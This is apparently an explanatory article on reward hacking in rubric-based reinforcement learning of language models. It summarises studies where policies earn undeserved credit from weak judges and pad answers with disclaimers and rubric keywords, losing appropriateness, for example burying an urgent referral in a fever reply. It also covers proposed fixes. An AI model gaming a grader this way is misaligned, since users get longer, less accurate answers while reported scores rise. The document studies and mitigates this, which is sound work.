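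Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. The reward-hacking scenarios are part of a tracker with 17 benchmarks. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* notes that Gray Swan introduced 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are among those compared.

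## What a written rubric leaves out

The maintainers who rejected working patches in METR's review could have turned their objections into a rubric, with criteria such as reusing existing functions and following the project's style. Developers use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions, which have no stored answer to compare against and no test to run. Rubrics, including those for mathematical derivations, are the main attempt to reward what an answer checker can't assess. How well they work depends on whether the judge applies the criteria correctly and on what the criteria leave out.

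### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two problems separately. In their formula, criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge sets *g*ₖ to 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

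*R* = [Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ (positive weights) + Σ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ) (negative weights)] / Σ |*w*ₖ|.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer says to cool the burn under running water (weight 5), lists signs that call for a doctor (3), and recommends butter (−2). An answer with only the cooling advice scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, including 2 points for not recommending butter. An answer that adds the warning signs but also recommends butter scores (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8, because it gains 3 points for the signs and loses only 2 for the butter. False statements about how burns heal would not lower either score, because no criterion covers them.

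The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. Every criterion in their data has a positive weight, although a few ask for the absence of a fault. In each domain, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. On the model's answers before GRPO training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

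### Credit for criteria that the answer does not meet

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

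With the weak judge, most of the credit the policy gained late in training was undeserved by the panel's standard. The same was true of larger policies. In medicine, the undeserved share for Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The measure may exaggerate the rise, because it counts a credit as new if it was missing at the previous check, even if the judge had given it earlier. Once real progress slows, more of the new credits may come from borderline verdicts that flip back and forth. But other evidence also shows that the weak judge's reward stopped tracking quality. In medicine, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising.

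HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about 19% of the gain (the paper's text gives 25%). Even so, the policy ended better than it began on this benchmark. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

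Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 undeserved credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds of error:

- **Partial fulfilment (36%).** The criterion requires several things, and the judge accepts an answer with only some of them. For example, the answer says to cool the burn but not to cover it.
- **Implied content (35%).** The judge credits something that the answer never states, such as that a minor burn needs no antibiotics, or accepts a claim without the required reason.
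- **Imprecise matching (29%).** The judge accepts a related idea, such as general first aid for burns in place of a specific cooling time.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Some of the errors attributed to the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes. When medical and science experts graded a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members matched the experts' verdicts about equally well, with F1 scores of around 80. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

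Regular checks by three frontier models are expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward gave no such warning because it kept rising until the end or close to it.

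The same test showed that the untrained model could already write most of what the rubrics required. It earned 0.75 from the panel with the medical rubric in its prompt, while the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without a rubric. The comparison favors the untrained model, because many criteria state the facts that an answer must include. Still, the policy scored lower partly because it had no list of the points in the hidden rubric, and it could partly make up for that by mentioning more points.

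### What rose and what fell

To find out what the rubrics omitted, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. When the panel members graded 500 pairs of answers with the rubric, they preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, they preferred the final policy when they used the rubric and the original model when they did not.

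The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A stronger training judge reduced the fall in the overall rating but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

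The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for including specified features. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Criteria that ask for facts, disclaimers or features of style carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that ask for correctness or the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get a certain elbow injury. The rubric asks for a brief, direct answer but also requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a numbered list of anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice.

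With such a rubric, an extra paragraph can gain credit by meeting a criterion and seldom loses any for being irrelevant or false. Longer answers therefore earn more reward, so under the covariance rule, training makes answers longer. In the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Reward models that penalize hedging have the opposite effect, but a standard disclaimer need not express doubt about any particular claim.

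This part of the evidence is correlational. The researchers compared checkpoints on the same prompt and found that answers meeting more presence criteria were longer (correlation 0.53) and made more claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). This comparison removed differences between prompts but not the shared trend over training, so any two quantities that rise during training will tend to correlate. The researchers did not test the cause directly by retraining the policy on rubrics with more weight on faults, and they ran each configuration only once.

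The correlation between presence criteria and the share of claims that were wrong was close to zero. The longer answers contained more errors largely because they contained more claims. This affects how to interpret the drop in factual correctness, because judges were instructed to base that rating on the number of false claims. An answer three times as long with the same error rate would get a lower rating, even though its claims were just as reliable.

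### Can judges without a rubric be trusted?

Removing the rubric does not make a judge neutral. In this comparison, the judge was instructed to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A judge following these instructions would favour the original model more than a reader who wanted every relevant detail would.

The size of the reversal also depends on the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model in about 57% of the untied cases, and the policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to faults. Those rubrics can't explain the preferences of judges who saw no rubric, because the policy wasn't trained on them either. But its answers to these prompts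 did lengthen less, by a factor of 1.7 compared with 2.8.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Its authors trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics in four domains, then had two judges compare its answers with the untrained model's without using a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the decided pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. On the same set of science answers, the figures were 1% and 90%. In creative and practical writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

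In science, the two judges apparently gave different weight to completeness. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked separately for unnecessary material, it passed at most 1% of the trained policy's answers that it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. It detected the padding but still preferred the trained policy's answers for their extra content.

A narrower test also supports the medical result. HealthBench includes physician-agreed criteria for whether an answer handles the decision well for the user, for instance by stating an emergency referral clearly. The study calls the score on these criteria appropriateness, and the score on HealthBench's more detailed criteria for each prompt coverage. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. To the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied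 with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, and its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where the average physician scored 0.65. The appropriateness score fell from 33.7 to 14.4 when GPT-5.6-luna was the judge, and from 78.0 to 69.8 when the judge came from the same family as the training judge. All three judges rated the answers less appropriate after medical training, but they differed greatly on how much. Neither this study nor that of Mahmoud and colleagues had physicians compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's.

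### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to the use of a weighted sum than to the wording of the criteria. In a weighted sum, a policy that misses the most important point can make up the lost reward by covering easier ones. To test this, the authors edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase, which should have made no difference, raised it by 1.1. Unlike the correlations across checkpoints, these edits change one thing at a time, so they show directly what raises or lowers the reward.

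The proposed repair, ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions. An answer earns a dimension's full weight if it meets all of that dimension's criteria, and nothing otherwise. In the burn example, one dimension could combine cooling the burn with avoiding butter (weight 7), and the other could contain the warning signs (weight 3). The answer with only the cooling advice would still earn 0.7, but the one that recommends butter would earn 0.3 instead of 0.8. A language model also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the dimension's credit.

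The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. The scores of trained policies are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
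| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum + appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric + appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Criteria may not need to hold jointly, however, because a judge that read the whole rubric and gave one score did as well as ProRubric. Both changes stop the policy from earning credit for each criterion separately. In science, where the criteria require substantive steps, neither grouping alone nor the single score helped much, but ProRubric recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost on a general test of appropriateness.

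A shorter length limit barely helped in medicine, although those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000. ProRubric's answers were longer, at 9,800 characters, but more appropriate, so length alone doesn't determine the appropriateness score. The policy still gains reward by adding material to satisfy more dimensions. A moderate KL penalty limited these additions, and with it ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, with answers of about 4,900 characters.

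The appropriateness criterion in the last two rows tests the effect of an omission more directly. An answer meets this criterion if it addresses the question, stays within the question's scope and suits the person asking. Adding the criterion to the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, and adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness by 6.3, without lowering coverage. But the criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' test, and the training judge applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked a sample of cases where that judge had marked the criterion as unmet on the untrained model's answers, and found 52% of the verdicts unwarranted. Adding a missing quality to a rubric can therefore help, but the judge may misapply the new criterion.

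None of these rewards restored the untrained model's appropriateness. Supervised fine-tuning did better, reaching 66.3 in medicine and matching ProRubric's HealthBench score. A rubric only selected the training examples, the best of six responses per prompt, so the policy could not search for new ways to satisfy it. The fine-tuned model's scores fell on other tests, including by 5.7 points on medical exam questions, where ProRubric's score barely fell.

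### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues keep the weighted sum but ignore a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three. They score all answers in a GRPO group with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remain comparable.

Randomly dropping criteria shrinks every answer's average lead over its group, and GRPO's normalisation largely removes this change in scale. But it also makes leads that depend on a few heavily weighted criteria noisier than leads spread over many. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single criterion of weight 4, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion thus receives a less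 reliable reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged the outputs during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored them for evaluation. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

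| Training | Medicine, best checkpoint | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best checkpoint | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy trained on the full rubric lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600, while the policy trained with dropped criteria lost 16.4. Using occasional checks by the stronger judge to pick the best checkpoint would help more. Even without dropout, the best checkpoint scored 10 points above the average late in training with dropout.

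The gain of about 2 points in medicine is uncertain because nearly every configuration had only one run. When the researchers repeated one (dropping half the criteria with the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine), the two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The same problem affects their refinement, which drops similarly worded criteria together so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same trick. They report that it gained 2.8 points in this setting, but that compares only the later runs, and in the earlier pair it scored 1.1 points lower.

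Random dropping also can't add a quality that the rubric never mentions. The stronger judge in these tests used rubrics too, so the results mainly concern undeserved credit. A policy could score well on the tests and still write answers that readers find too long.

### Credit for empty assurances

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) focuses on the judge's tendency to give credit for content that is missing altogether. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines vary between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

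One test measured how often judges give credit for content that has been removed. GPT-5.5 was asked to edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, deleting everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points compared with deleting generic statements. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

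A single undeserved award can reverse the direction of a GRPO update. If four answers earn 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, GRPO makes the first more probable because its reward is above the average of 0.525. But if 0.2 of that reward was undeserved, the answer should have scored 0.4, below the corrected average of 0.475, and GRPO should have made it less probable.

MetaRubric has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the answer and the permitted evidence support it. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. In the stent example, the missing question makes the second score zero, so the criterion scores zero even if the first score is too generous.

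Two further terms apply to the whole answer, including parts that no criterion covers. The first caps the reward at a score for how well the evidence supports all of the answer's claims. The second then multiplies the reward by (1 + *Q*)/2, where *Q* is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. A padded answer with a rubric score of 0.8 and *Q* = 0.2 would earn 0.48, assuming its claims are well supported. This lowers the reward for answers that lack the qualities that declined in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, but a language model still has to judge those qualities.

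The method also revises the rubric between stages of training. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, but a minor criterion can't weigh more than an essential one of the same type. It can clarify wording, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with reference judgments on separate cases and keeps the original meaning. Randomly dropping criteria doesn't clarify the vague ones that remain.

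Fan and Yoon report that their method beat GRPO with a fixed judge by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard. The method also trains on altered versions of each prompt and rewards responses from which a small model can answer factual questions, so it is unclear from these gains how much the revised criteria or the stricter credit contributed.

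A stricter rule would require the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion, so that a program could confirm it exists. In the stent example, the answer contains no question about location for the judge to quote. The judge could still quote the sentence about regional guidelines and treat it as close enough. About a fifth of the undeserved credits in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues came from matching only the general topic. Quotation also works only for criteria that require an answer to contain something, since no passage can prove that the rest of the answer is free of errors or padding.
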